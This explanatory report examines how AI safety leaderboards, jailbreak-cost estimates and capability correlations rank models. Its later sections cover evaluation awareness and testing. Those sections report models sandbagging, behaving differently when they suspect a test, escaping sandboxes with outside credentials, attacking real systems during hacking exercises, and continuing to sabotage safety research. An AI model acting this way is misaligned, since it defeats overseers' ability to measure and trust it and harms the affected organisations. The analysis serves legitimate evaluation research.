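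The judge's errors can also change between versions of a model. A developer might train a model to give safe, partial answers where it used to refuse. A judge that relies on refusal phrases would count those answers as successful attacks, and the measured success rate would suddenly rise. Testers can guard against this by having people label a fresh sample of replies from each version. They can also keep some requests and attacks secret, and report results for newly added attacks separately so that results on the older ones remain comparable across versions.

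## What safety leaderboards rank

Which AI model counts as safest depends on the leaderboard. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, grades nine AI companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The index also lists how eight of their models did on four sets of safety tests in May 2026. Alibaba's Qwen came first on HELM Safety, Z.ai's GLM on AIR-Bench, and Claude Opus 4.7 on both TrustLLM and the CAIS dashboard. Mistral's model came last on all four.

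| Model | HELM Safety | AIR-Bench | TrustLLM | CAIS dashboard (lower is safer) | Company's grade |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 34.8 | C+ |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.58 | 42.3 | C |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 57.7 | C |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 54.5 | D− |
| Qwen3.6 Max | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 56.3 | D− |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 47.1 | F |
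| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 60.2 | F |
| Mistral Large | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 69.3 | F |

These rankings can all be accurate because they measure different things. HELM Safety and AIR-Bench score replies to hazardous prompts. TrustLLM and the CAIS dashboard average scores for different traits, such as honesty and privacy. The grades in the last column rate how companies manage risk. Another kind of leaderboard, not included in the table, estimates what it costs to break a model's safeguards.

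### Replies to hazardous prompts

*HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) averages a model's scores on five existing tests. Three consist of harmful requests. The fourth, XSTest, mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones that sound dangerous, so it also penalizes needless refusals. Two judge models grade the replies to these four. The fifth, BBQ, is a multiple-choice test of social bias, and a program checks whether each answer exactly matches the right one.

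Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.00 on BBQ. Each question has three possible answers, so guessing would score about 0.33, and a zero probably means the scoring program couldn't read the model's answers. Gemini's published average of 0.87 excludes the zero. Including it would lower the average to 0.70. Mistral's model also scored worse than guessing, at 0.14, but its average of 0.67 includes that result. Excluding it would raise the average to about 0.80, level with DeepSeek's.

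HarmBench is one of the five tests. According to Stanford AIMS's *HarmBench*, HELM Safety sends the test's requests with no attack, so a high score shows only that a model refuses when somebody asks plainly. The Future of Life Institute describes HarmBench as a measure of jailbreak resistance, which fits the original version, with its 16 methods of attack, better than HELM Safety's. Stanford AIMS lists XSTest and the three tests of harmful requests as saturated. The top three models in the table are within 0.02 of each other, so their order means little. The leaderboard is unlikely to get harder tests, because Stanford stopped planning new evaluations for it in June 2026, as systems-analysis.ru's *HELM Benchmark* reports.

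AIR-Bench has 5,694 requests in 314 risk categories drawn from regulations and company policies. Its score is the share of requests that a model refuses, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect 1. GLM 5.1 has the highest AIR-Bench score in the table, 0.94, and by far the lowest XSTest score, 0.46, so it may be refusing many harmless requests. That can't be the whole explanation, because it also did worst of the eight models on SimpleSafetyTests, which consists of blunt harmful requests.

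AIR-Bench scores can change quickly. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025) listed 0.55 for Z.ai's GLM-4.5-Air, 0.48 for DeepSeek's R1 and 0.40 for Grok 4. Six months later, newer models from the same companies scored 0.94, 0.78 and 0.77. Over the same period, the institute's overall grade for Z.ai fell from D to D−.

AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, gives grades instead of a numerical ranking. Ghosh, Frase and colleagues (2025) present it in *AILuminate* as the first comprehensive industry-standard benchmark for the risk and reliability of AI products. According to MLCommons' *A collaborative, transparent approach to safer AI*, it covers twelve hazard categories, with 12,000 public prompts for practice and 12,000 private ones for the official test. A group of evaluator models checks replies against a written standard.

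MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* explains that systems get one of five grades, from Poor to Excellent, for each hazard and overall. Broad grades avoid ranking systems by differences of a hundredth of a point. However, most of the grades depend on how a system compares with two open-weight reference models, so a reader can't tell from the grade alone how often the system fails. If the reference models broke the standard on 5% of prompts, a system that did equally well would still give about 600 violating replies in the official test. MLCommons also says the results are limited because there are infinitely many possible prompts and because automatic grading of subjective criteria adds noise.

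AILuminate's main test doesn't measure resistance to attack, so MLCommons has drafted a separate jailbreak benchmark. It applies publicly known attacks and reports what MLCommons calls the Resilience Gap:

resilience gap = safety without attacks − safety under attack

The drop in a model's safety score under attack can mislead on its own. If model A's score drops from 99 to 80 and model B's drops from 85 to 75, B has the smaller drop, but A scores higher both with and without attacks.

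### The effort needed to break safeguards

Harmful requests sent without any attack can fail to separate a well-defended model from a poorly defended one. Timm and colleagues, who produced FAR.AI's leaderboard, sent each model 360 such requests, ten times each. Claude Fable 5 never gave a harmful answer, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol each answered one request at least once, and Grok 4.5 answered 15. Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol tied on this test, but when FAR.AI attacked the models, it found 249 universal jailbreaks for Gemini and none for GPT-5.6 Sol.

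The leaderboard estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on more than three quarters of the requests in a dangerous domain such as biology or hacking. All four models were tested with the same attacks and scored by the same judge, so their results are easier to compare than raw attack success rates from different tests.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement of the results, reports that finding a universal jailbreak cost $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Timm and colleagues estimate that finding one for either Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol would cost more than $14,000, if one exists among the kinds of attack they tried. They can't rank those two models against each other because both figures are lower limits.

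The $58 and $278 are averages: the total cost of a random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found, which was 63 for Grok and 18 for Gemini. Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost to an attacker who needs only one. Roughly:

cost ≈ price per attempt × attacks tried before one works × attempts per attack

Timm and colleagues adjusted their estimate for near-duplicate attacks and for the cost of confirming that an attack works reliably. For hacking requests on Grok 4.5, the same experiment gives a simple average of $24, an adjusted estimate of $206, and an estimate of $954 for an attacker who tests every attack in full. The order of the models stayed the same under every setting they tried, so the ranking deserves more trust than the dollar figures.

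The price per attempt depends on what the developer charges for the model. If xAI doubled its prices, Grok would cost twice as much to break, though its safeguards would be no better. The announcement also exaggerates by suggesting that $58 bought an attack that worked in every domain. The $58 is an average for jailbreaks that were universal in at least one domain, and the random search found none that were universal in biology for any of the four models.

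The leaderboard also ranks a whole service, including the filters around the model. A filter blocked all the plain requests to Claude Fable 5 before the model could reply. A customer using the same model without that filter might get different results.

Timm and colleagues checked that replies were specific and relevant, but not that the harmful instructions were correct. They cite research suggesting that jailbreaks no longer make the most capable models much less accurate. The outside experts who reviewed the chemistry and explosives requests sometimes disagreed about whether a request was clearly harmful. Neither problem seems large enough to explain a gap between hundreds of universal jailbreaks and none.

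FAR.AI calls its leaderboard a floor, not a certificate of security. It argues that an attacker who fails with one model will try others, so overall security depends heavily on the weakest model available. That model may not be on the leaderboard, which covers only models whose developers keep the weights private. The Future of Life Institute notes that DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral publish the weights of their leading models with no protection against users removing the safeguards.

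In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on tests since November 2023, the UK AI Security Institute measured the effort needed to get past safeguards by how long experts took. Its red-teamers once needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak and later needed several hours, a roughly 40-fold improvement in protection, according to the technology news site UKTN (2025). The institute could still get around the safeguards of every system it tested. Like FAR.AI, it found large differences between developers and between kinds of misuse, according to the trade association techUK.

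Hours of expert work and dollars spent on automated search aren't interchangeable. At $200 an hour, eight hours of an expert's time would cost $1,600, far less than FAR.AI's $14,000. The UK AI Security Institute tested earlier models, so this doesn't contradict FAR.AI's estimate, but it shows why the estimate applies only to an attacker who searches the way FAR.AI did. FAR.AI's tests leave out adaptive attacks such as the automated technique the institute announced in February 2026, which finds universal jailbreaks even in the best-defended systems.

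### A mixed dashboard

The Center for AI Safety ranks models by their average score on six tests, from 0 to 100, where lower is safer. Its *AI Safety Newsletter #66* describes the tests. One measures how readily a model answers virology questions that could help someone cause harm, and another measures how well it resists attacks when acting as an agent. The other four measure overconfidence on difficult academic questions, lying under pressure (MASK), deception in text-based games (Machiavelli), and harmful actions in text-based adventures (TextQuests).

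Averaging these scores treats very different failures as interchangeable. A model that answers more of the dangerous virology questions can keep the same average by being less overconfident on academic questions.

The six tests have equal weight, but those with a wider spread of scores have more influence on the ranking. The eight models' scores range from 42.3 to 100 on virology but only from 52.0 to 66.1 on deception in games, so virology affects the order far more. Claude Opus 4.7 leads GPT-5.5 by 7.5 points overall, and nearly 7 of those points come from virology. Without that test, their scores would be 33.3 and 33.9.

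A model's virology score is also a poor guide to how well it resists attack. Grok 4.3 scored 43.9, almost as good as Opus 4.7, while GPT-5.5 scored a worse 84.0. But FAR.AI's expert found ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3, and FAR.AI found none in any domain for GPT-5.5. The dashboard asks its virology questions directly, and many of them could come from legitimate researchers. FAR.AI chose requests with little legitimate use and then attacked the safeguards, so a model can be permissive with the dashboard's questions and still be well defended against FAR.AI's attacks.

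Missing results can change the order too. Qwen has no score for agent attacks, so its 56.3 is an average of five tests. That puts it just ahead of Gemini at 57.7. To stay ahead on all six, Qwen would need to score below 64.5 on agent attacks, where GLM, Grok, DeepSeek and Mistral scored between 75.8 and 90.9.

When the dashboard launched in late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 ranked first with 33.6. In May 2026, Opus 4.7 scored 34.8, so by this measure Anthropic's newer model was no safer.

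### How weights decide the order

Suppose model A scores 98 on refusing harmful requests and 70 on resisting attacks, while model B scores 90 and 80. A leaderboard that weights the two scores equally ranks B first by one point, but one that weights refusals at 0.7 and attack resistance at 0.3 ranks A first.

The weight at which the two models tie is easy to calculate:

weight on refusals at a tie = B's lead on attacks ÷ (A's lead on refusals + B's lead on attacks)

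The two models tie when refusals count for 10 ÷ (8 + 10), or about 56%, of the total. Anyone who thinks refusals should count for more than that should prefer A. The same calculation shows how fragile a published ranking is. If the models tie at a weight close to the one the publisher chose, a small change in that weight could reverse the ranking.

On the CAIS dashboard, each of the other seven models beats Opus 4.7 on at least one test, so each would rank above Opus under some set of weights, though the weights might have to be absurd. Mistral's model beats Opus only on TextQuests, by 1.3 points. To overtake Opus, it would need TextQuests to have about 89% of the total weight, even if the rest went to Machiavelli, the test where it trails by the least. GPT-5.5 beats Opus on MASK and would overtake it if MASK had 59% of the weight and the other five tests shared the rest equally. A buyer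 who cared mainly about honesty could reasonably choose those weights, though they are still far from the equal weights CAIS uses.

### Company practices

The Future of Life Institute's grades are mostly about companies, not models. The Summer 2026 edition has 37 indicators in six domains, including risk assessment, whistleblower protection and plans for controlling far more capable systems. Seven outside experts read evidence the institute had collected up to June 3, and each graded the domains they knew about. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain grades. Anthropic got the highest score, 2.66 on a scale where an A is 4.0, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01.

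Four of the nine indicators in one domain, Current Harms, are model test results. If the experts weighted those nine equally, the tests would make up about 7% of a company's overall score. Alibaba can therefore have the top model on HELM Safety and still get a D−. It has no published safety framework, and the experts failed it on risk assessment and existential safety.

The experts could weigh the indicators within a domain however they liked, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the experts disagreed or whether Z.ai's 0.88 is meaningfully different from Alibaba's 0.87. Letter grades can also exaggerate small differences. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C with a score 0.02 below the value of a C+.

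An index of practices can cover things that no prompt would reveal, such as whether outsiders tested a model before its release or whether employees can safely report problems. However, it relies mainly on what companies disclose. The institute says it often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice and has to assume official reports are truthful. Some indicators directly reward disclosure, such as whether a company answered the institute's survey, which five of the nine did.

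Other indicators involve contested policy judgments. One is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it is safe. Another, new in this edition, concerns military uses of AI. Even a buyer who agrees with these priorities might learn little from the grade about whether a particular model will leak customers' data.

### Safety or general capability

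Larger models trained on more data tend to do better on most benchmarks, including many that are supposed to measure safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how closely safety scores track general capability. The title is their word for presenting capability gains as progress on safety.

The test starts with a table of many models' scores on ordinary capability benchmarks. The researchers put the scores on a common scale, then find the weighted combination that captures as much of the variation between models as possible:

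capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₖzₖ

Each z is a model's standardized score on one of k benchmarks, and each w is that benchmark's weight. This combination is the first principal component. It serves as a measure of general capability because models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the others. The last step is to correlate the models' capability scores with their scores on a safety benchmark. A correlation of 0.9 would mean that capability statistically accounts for 81% of the variation in safety scores.

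Ren and colleagues found that capability largely explained the differences between models on many safety benchmarks. They recommend that safety researchers concentrate on measures that don't closely follow scale.

A safety score that measures overconfidence can improve without any work on safety. Suppose a model reports 90% confidence in every answer but gets only 20% right, so its confidence is 70 points too high. If a more knowledgeable version still reports 90% confidence but gets 60% right, the error falls to 30 points, even though the model is no better at judging which of its answers are right.

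A high correlation means that a benchmark's scores add little information about these models beyond how capable they are, and that a rising score is weak evidence of separate safety work. The benchmark may still measure something important. The correlation also doesn't prove that capability caused the safety scores to rise, since the companies that train the largest models may also spend the most on safety.

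Greater capability can also reduce some harms by itself. A model that knows more medicine will give fewer dangerously wrong answers about drug doses. Scores on a good test of harms caused by mistakes should therefore correlate with capability. This applies much less to misuse, because a more capable model can give a criminal better help when its safeguards fail.

A low correlation with capability doesn't prove that a safety test is good either, because a benchmark that scored models at random would also have almost no correlation with capability.

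*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined newer models, mostly from 2024 and 2025. It measured capability more narrowly than Ren and colleagues did, using two tests of academic knowledge, MMLU and GPQA. Among about 20 models, capability correlated at 0.60 with success at customer-service tasks, but only at 0.08 with resistance to jailbreaks. Its correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios was −0.44, so the more capable models tended to behave worse in those scenarios.

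With more models added, for a total of about 40, the correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks weakened to −0.16, and the correlation with jailbreak resistance rose to 0.34. The changes could be due to chance. These results don't support a general rule that safety scores just measure capability, and they show how much the correlations depend on which models and tests researchers choose.

What a safety leaderboard ranks can depend on how it scores a single test. In R-Judge, models label records of an agent's actions as safe or unsafe. Capability, as measured by MMLU, had a correlation of 0.71 with accuracy averaged over both kinds of record, but only 0.16 with accuracy on the safe ones. The benchmark's official score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. A program that called every record unsafe would score 0.69,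 higher than five of the 21 models.

Wang and colleagues also compared how R-Judge and two other agent-safety benchmarks ranked the same 18 models. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, came first on AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks. It came second to last on InjecAgent, which tests whether they obey malicious instructions hidden in the data they read. AgentHarm gives credit for safety when an agent tries to do harm and fails, so a model can look safe because it is incompetent. Llama-3.1-8B answered only 30% of GPQA's questions correctly, when guessing would get about 25%.

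Comparing only a few models can produce correlations by chance. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between two of the benchmarks across seven models, which looked like a trade-off, but the correlation was 0.02 across 18 models. About a quarter of random groups of seven from the same 18 gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. The Future of Life Institute's table has only eight models, so any relationship between its columns could easily be chance.

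### What 210 safety benchmarks cover

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, January 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 of them (81%) test only for known risks, using prompts or triggers fixed in advance. Another 33 search for new examples of known kinds of risk, and only two look for kinds of failure that nobody had anticipated. Of the 210 benchmarks, 72 state which risks they cover and which they leave out.

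Most benchmarks also don't measure how severe a failure is. In 166 of them, the main or only result is a pass or fail rate, which gives an insulting joke the same weight as usable instructions for a weapon. Only 36 have levels of severity, and 14 of those justify the levels with earlier research, industry standards or usage policies. An average of many pass or fail rates doesn't measure severity either.

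Failure rates also leave out how often people make each kind of request. Yu and colleagues propose multiplying the two:

estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests of that kind

One example uses Claude 3 Haiku, an old model, and a collection of real chatbot conversations. The model refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 95.1% of hateful or toxic ones. These rates differ by only 2.7 percentage points, but hateful requests were nearly three times as common in the conversations, so the estimated frequency of failures is about 1 in 100,000 queries for self-harm and 7 in 100,000 for hateful content.

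This assumes that people word their requests much like those in the benchmark, and that the model would refuse them equally often. It also leaves out severity. One reply that encourages a suicidal person could do more harm than seven hateful jokes, so a developer that worked only on the most frequent failure could neglect a more harmful one. Yu and colleagues therefore recommend estimating both the likelihood and the severity of each harm, as safety engineers do in other industries.

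## Whether models behave in tests as they do in use

Yu and colleagues estimated how often a model fails in use by assuming that it would refuse real requests as often as benchmark requests. Every safety score depends on a similar assumption, which is wrong if a model can tell a test from ordinary use and behaves differently in each. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's recognition that it is probably in a test.

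A model that suspects it is being tested threatens the reliability of safety scores far more than that of coding scores. Such a model can refuse a request it would otherwise have answered, which takes no new ability. But recognizing that a bug comes from SWE-bench won't raise the score of a model that can't fix it, unless the model also remembers the answer or looks for a way to cheat, as the OpenAI agents that attacked their grader did.

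### Failing on purpose

Developers put tighter safeguards on models that do well on tests of dangerous abilities, such as hacking. A model could therefore avoid restrictions by deliberately scoring low, which is known as sandbagging.

One way to test whether a model underperforms on purpose is to give it ten multiple-choice questions and let it come across a document from its developers. In the document, the developers say they hope for a low score and will remove some of the model's knowledge if it does too well. If the model answers fewer questions correctly than it does without the document, it is probably holding back.

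Without such a comparison, a low score is hard to interpret. GPT-6.2 Astra's results fell slightly on some of OpenAI's biology tests. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi wondered whether the model was sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, but admitted to worrying about this regardless of these scores. A small drop could also come from chance or a change in training. Anthropic found no sandbagging when it monitored Mythos 5.1, but a deliberately wrong answer can look just like an honest mistake. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute tested ten detection methods in an auditing game, in which investigators try to identify models that are hiding abilities.

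Sandbagging can only lower a coding score, so a high score is still evidence of ability. It undermines the reassurance that low scores are supposed to give on tests of dangerous abilities.

### How often models suspect a test

Alignment evaluations test whether a model acts as its developers intend, rather than what it is able to do. AISI, which tests some models before their release, described recent results in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 also reported this figure in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

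Anthropic's own figure for Mythos 5.2, 43%, is a narrower measure. It is the share of test transcripts in which readings of the model's internal activity connected awareness of a test to a particular choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that an investigator used tools to read this activity, and a judge then scored each transcript from 1 to 10, with 6 or more indicating such a connection. The share was 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

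How often models voice suspicion of being tested depends on what counts as suspicion. *Value Leakage* (2026) counts hedged remarks such as "this might be a test". Changes in a model's phrasing can also affect the rate. Mythos Preview, an earlier model, made about 30% more remarks about being tested than Opus 4.6 did. According to the notes in *Evaluation Awareness*, Anthropic attributed the difference mostly to more frequent and differently worded refusals, not to a large change in how the model reasoned about tests.

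Models may also distinguish tests from ordinary use even when their output contains no mention of a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a simple classifier trained on the internal activity of six models. Given one test prompt and one ordinary prompt, it would pick out the test more than 70% of the time for every model, compared with 50% for guessing. This shows that the models' internal activity differs between the two kinds of prompt, but not that this difference affects their behavior.

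Agents can also find clues in their surroundings. AISI ran an open-source agent in a sandbox, a closed-off environment for testing. Although AISI had tried to prevent it, the agent identified the institute by name, identified one of the human operators, and reconstructed part of the institute's research history.

Models sometimes express suspicion that they are being tested even when they are in real use. In an OpenAI study of six models, they did so in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, depending on the model, and in 4.6% to 23.5% of the real coding sessions that OpenAI examined, according to the Brazilian magazine Exame (*IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas*, 2026).

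### What a low rate could hide

Suppose a model recognizes a share q of the tests it takes. It misbehaves at rate a when it recognizes a test and at rate b when it doesn't. Then:

measured rate = q × a + (1 − q) × b

A hypothetical model that recognizes 96% of tests, never misbehaves in those, and misbehaves in 5% of the rest would have a measured misbehavior rate of 0.2% (4% × 5%). If it never suspected a test in real use, it would misbehave in 5% of sessions, 25 times the measured rate. If it wrongly suspected a test in 20% of real sessions and behaved well in those, it would still misbehave in 4% of all sessions.

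If the same model had recognized only half of the tests, its measured rate would have been 2.5%. A developer could therefore report a large safety improvement between two versions when the newer one had only become better at recognizing tests.

Running more of the same tests is an inefficient way to measure how often a model misbehaves when it doesn't recognize a test. In 1,000 runs, the hypothetical model would fail to recognize about 40 of them as tests and misbehave in about two of those. Two cases in 40 are consistent with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to 17%.

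Anthropic's latest results may not show how its models behave in real use. The company gave its models more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, and they could solve most tasks only by escaping it. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. Anthropic said that the new model voiced suspicion of tests more often than other recent Claude models, which makes its behavior in real use harder to predict.

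Suspicion alone could explain the drop from 39% to 3.1%. If Mythos 5 never suspected a test, and Mythos 5.2 was just as inclined to leave the sandbox except when it suspected one, Mythos 5.2 would have to recognize 92% of the scenarios as tests to account for the whole drop. That is below the 96% in AISI's test, but AISI used different scenarios, and considering that something might be a test is weaker than recognizing one.

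Results from other Claude models make it less convincing that test awareness explains how models behave. Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 had almost the same awareness in Anthropic's internal audit, 36% and 35%, but Opus 5.5 went outside the sandbox in 3.3% of scenarios and Mythos 5.1 in 21%. Awareness can't explain much of that gap unless it differed far more between the two models in the sandbox scenarios than in the audit. Something else, probably training, made Opus 5.5 better behaved in these scenarios. Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of training or because they know they are being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

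Even a result of zero may not show how a model behaves in use, because the model may have recognized the test. In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute tested whether models would continue attempts to sabotage AI safety research. Mythos Preview did so 7% of the time, Sonnet 4.6 did in 4% of cases, Opus 4.6 in 3%, and Opus 4.7 in none. The institute advised caution about these results, partly because models were becoming more aware of tests. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of one model because the model appeared to recognize the evaluation.

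### Whether suspicion changes behavior

A model that writes "this may be a test" might have behaved the same way without suspecting one. In its published principles for Claude, Anthropic permits the model to say that it suspects a test but asks it to behave consistently either way. If it did, the rates a and b in the formula would be equal, and even 96% awareness would not distort the score. cheema complains that Anthropic reports how common awareness is but hardly estimates how much it changes Mythos 5.2's behavior, or in which direction.

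We can't tell whether recognizing a test changes a model's behavior just by comparing transcripts that mention a test with transcripts that don't. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Aranguri and Bloom in which models often behaved more safely when they voiced awareness of being tested. But models tend to make the clearest remarks about testing in the most extreme scenarios, where they may refuse a request simply because it is extreme.

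Experiments that alter a model's awareness of being tested are better evidence, but their results conflict. Schoen and colleagues (2025) added or removed thoughts about testing in models' written reasoning, and the rate of covert actions changed. Knecht and colleagues (2026) made similar edits to the reasoning of open-weight models and found small effects at most. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) instead adjusted models' internal activity to make them more or less aware of a test. This changed their safety-related behavior, but the size and even the direction of the change varied from model to model.

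Editing a model's written reasoning may also leave in place its suspicion that it is being tested. Deckenbach and colleagues (2026) suggest that a model that has learned during training what evaluations look like may behave more safely in them without ever writing that it is in one. Deleting a sentence about tests would then change little, and the small effects that Knecht and colleagues found would not show that awareness of being tested is harmless.

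Hua and colleagues (2025) got around part of this problem by training a model to add type hints to its code whenever it recognized a test. They then adjusted its internal activity until it acted in a test as it did with real users. Other researchers have since used this set-up to study silent awareness, because the type hints show that the model has recognized a test even when it doesn't mention one. The original experiment shows that the adjustment can work on a model with a simple, planted difference. But nobody knows beforehand how an ordinary model should behave in use, and outside testers often lack the access to its internals that the method requires.

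Training models not to recognize tests has proved difficult. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a researcher describes a short training run meant to reduce scheming. The team filtered out every example where the model showed awareness of being tested, but that awareness still rose during training.

### When suspicion makes behavior worse

Models may behave better in tests than in use, but a model that thinks nothing around it is real may also behave worse. AISI gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access and without the model's usual hacking safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

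*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise in simulation. The model often reasoned that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation, and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. If that belief caused the attacks, a model might be safer in ordinary use than in the test. But the belief looks at least partly like an excuse, because the model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. The paper recommends counting bad behavior as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

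Under that advice, bad behavior in a suspected test is a warning, because the model may also mistake real use for a test. Good behavior is much weaker evidence of how the model will act in use, since a safe model and one that is careful only because it suspects a test would both behave well.

### Tests made from real use

If models show signs of suspecting a test less often in real sessions, an evaluator can build tests from those sessions. The evaluator takes a record of somebody's work with an agent, removes private details, and has a new model continue from partway through. The files, half-finished tasks and vague requests are then real, and the evaluator has to add only the temptation to misbehave.

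Ivanov reports that he has made a set of alignment tests, called LURE, that are indistinguishable from production data (records of real use). He accepts that models may suspect a test all the time, provided they suspect it equally in real sessions. In the invented example, a model that suspected a test in 96% of both test and real sessions would misbehave in 0.2% of each, so the test score would be accurate. The score would become inaccurate if the model later learned to tell the two apart.

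An evaluator can check whether models can tell tests from real use by mixing transcripts of both and asking the models to sort them. Needham and colleagues (2025) found that leading models sorted them with accuracy well above chance when the test transcripts came from existing evaluations. If a model failed to sort them, that would be encouraging, but the model could still be detecting a difference without reporting it.

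Evaluators can't base every test on records of real use. Few users have ever given an agent the chance to sabotage safety research, so an evaluator testing for this has to invent most of the scenario. The rarest and most serious kinds of misbehavior will therefore be the hardest to test realistically.

### Counting what happens in use

The most direct check is to compare a model's rate of misbehavior in tests with its rate in use. Anthropic reports that certain unwanted actions appeared in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored for Mythos 5.1. The same model's rate in the sandbox scenarios was 21%, but those scenarios were designed to elicit misbehavior, and the two figures count different things. A completion is a single output, and an agent may produce hundreds in one task. If a task took 200 completions, a rate of 0.01% per completion could mean that up to 2% of tasks contained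 an unwanted action.

Such cases are also hard to find. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude broke into real systems during hacking tests. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it. A first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a group of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

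Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is a rate of one in 47,000, and four in 481 million is one in 120 million. Neither figure is the rate at which Claude breaks into systems when it has the chance, because Claude had no chance to do so in most of the larger set. Calculating a useful rate requires counting the opportunities as well as the incidents.

Counts from different companies are even harder to compare. TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister* reports that OpenAI has notified more than 100 organizations of unauthorized activity by its agents, while Anthropic has disclosed two events and Meta and Google one each. One attack can affect many organizations. A company that searches 481 million transcripts will also find more incidents than a company that doesn't search, so ranking companies by these counts would make those that search thoroughly look worse.

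A convincing study would take the same kinds of task from tests and from real use, and apply the same definition of misbehavior and detection method to both. The researchers would plant known cases of misbehavior in each set to see what share the method finds. They would also assign cues at random, so that some copies of a task looked like a test and others did not. They would then compare misbehavior between the two groups, counting all runs whether or not the model mentioned a test.

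Samples from real use would have to be very large. If one session in 10,000 contained misbehavior, researchers would need about 30,000 sessions for a 95% chance of including at least one case, and many more to compare two models. Only the developers have that many records, and outsiders would need access to those records to check the count.

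## How much weight buyers should give the scores

Buyers can test a product on their own work before paying for it, although they can't search the developer's transcripts. How much public scores should count depends on the decision they are making.

Public scores are most useful for drawing up a shortlist. A model that scores far below the others in the same test and set-up probably isn't worth a trial. The cutoff should be generous, because a trial will reveal weak products on the shortlist but not good ones left off it. Changing the scaffold alone has moved a model's score by 15 points, so a buyer might keep every product within 15 points of the leader. Practical limits can rule out more products. Fortune (2025) mentions models that respond too slowly for live use, need more memory than the device has, or can't run on a company's own servers when its data rules require it.

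Buyers should give public scores little weight when choosing between finalists. The gap between the finalists' scores will usually be small enough to be due to chance, and maintainers reject some patches that pass a benchmark's tests. If the finalists tie in a trial, price is a better tiebreaker than a two-point difference on a benchmark.

A resolve rate gives almost no guidance on how closely to supervise a product, because it doesn't show which tasks will fail or how much damage a failure will do. Scores that count a task as solved only if every one of several attempts succeeds are more useful, since a large drop from the one-try score is a reason not to leave the product unattended. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends giving an agent more freedom one kind of action at a time, based on how often people approve or change what it proposes. For example, an agent might be allowed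 to update documentation unsupervised while a person still approves every change to the payment system.

Buyers need to decide on each update separately, because a higher average score can hide losses. A new version that passes 30 tasks the old one failed, but fails 20 the old one passed, scores higher overall, yet those 20 may include work a buyer relies on. A published score is a reason to test the new version, but only a test on the buyer's own tasks can show what it has lost.

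### How firms choose now

There is little good evidence on how firms use scores. The survey of chief information officers that Ganhotra cites found that they routinely consult benchmark scores, but it did not find that the scores decided many purchases. Some of the other surveys are run by venture capital firms, which often invest in AI companies. One of these, a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, found that 78% of the officers surveyed had OpenAI models in production. The figure for Anthropic was 44%, or more than 63% including firms that were still testing its models.

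If those figures are roughly right, at least a fifth of the firms used both suppliers, and almost as many were testing Anthropic's models without yet relying on them. That would mean trials were common, but the figures don't show how careful the trials were or how much benchmark scores influenced which models the firms tried.

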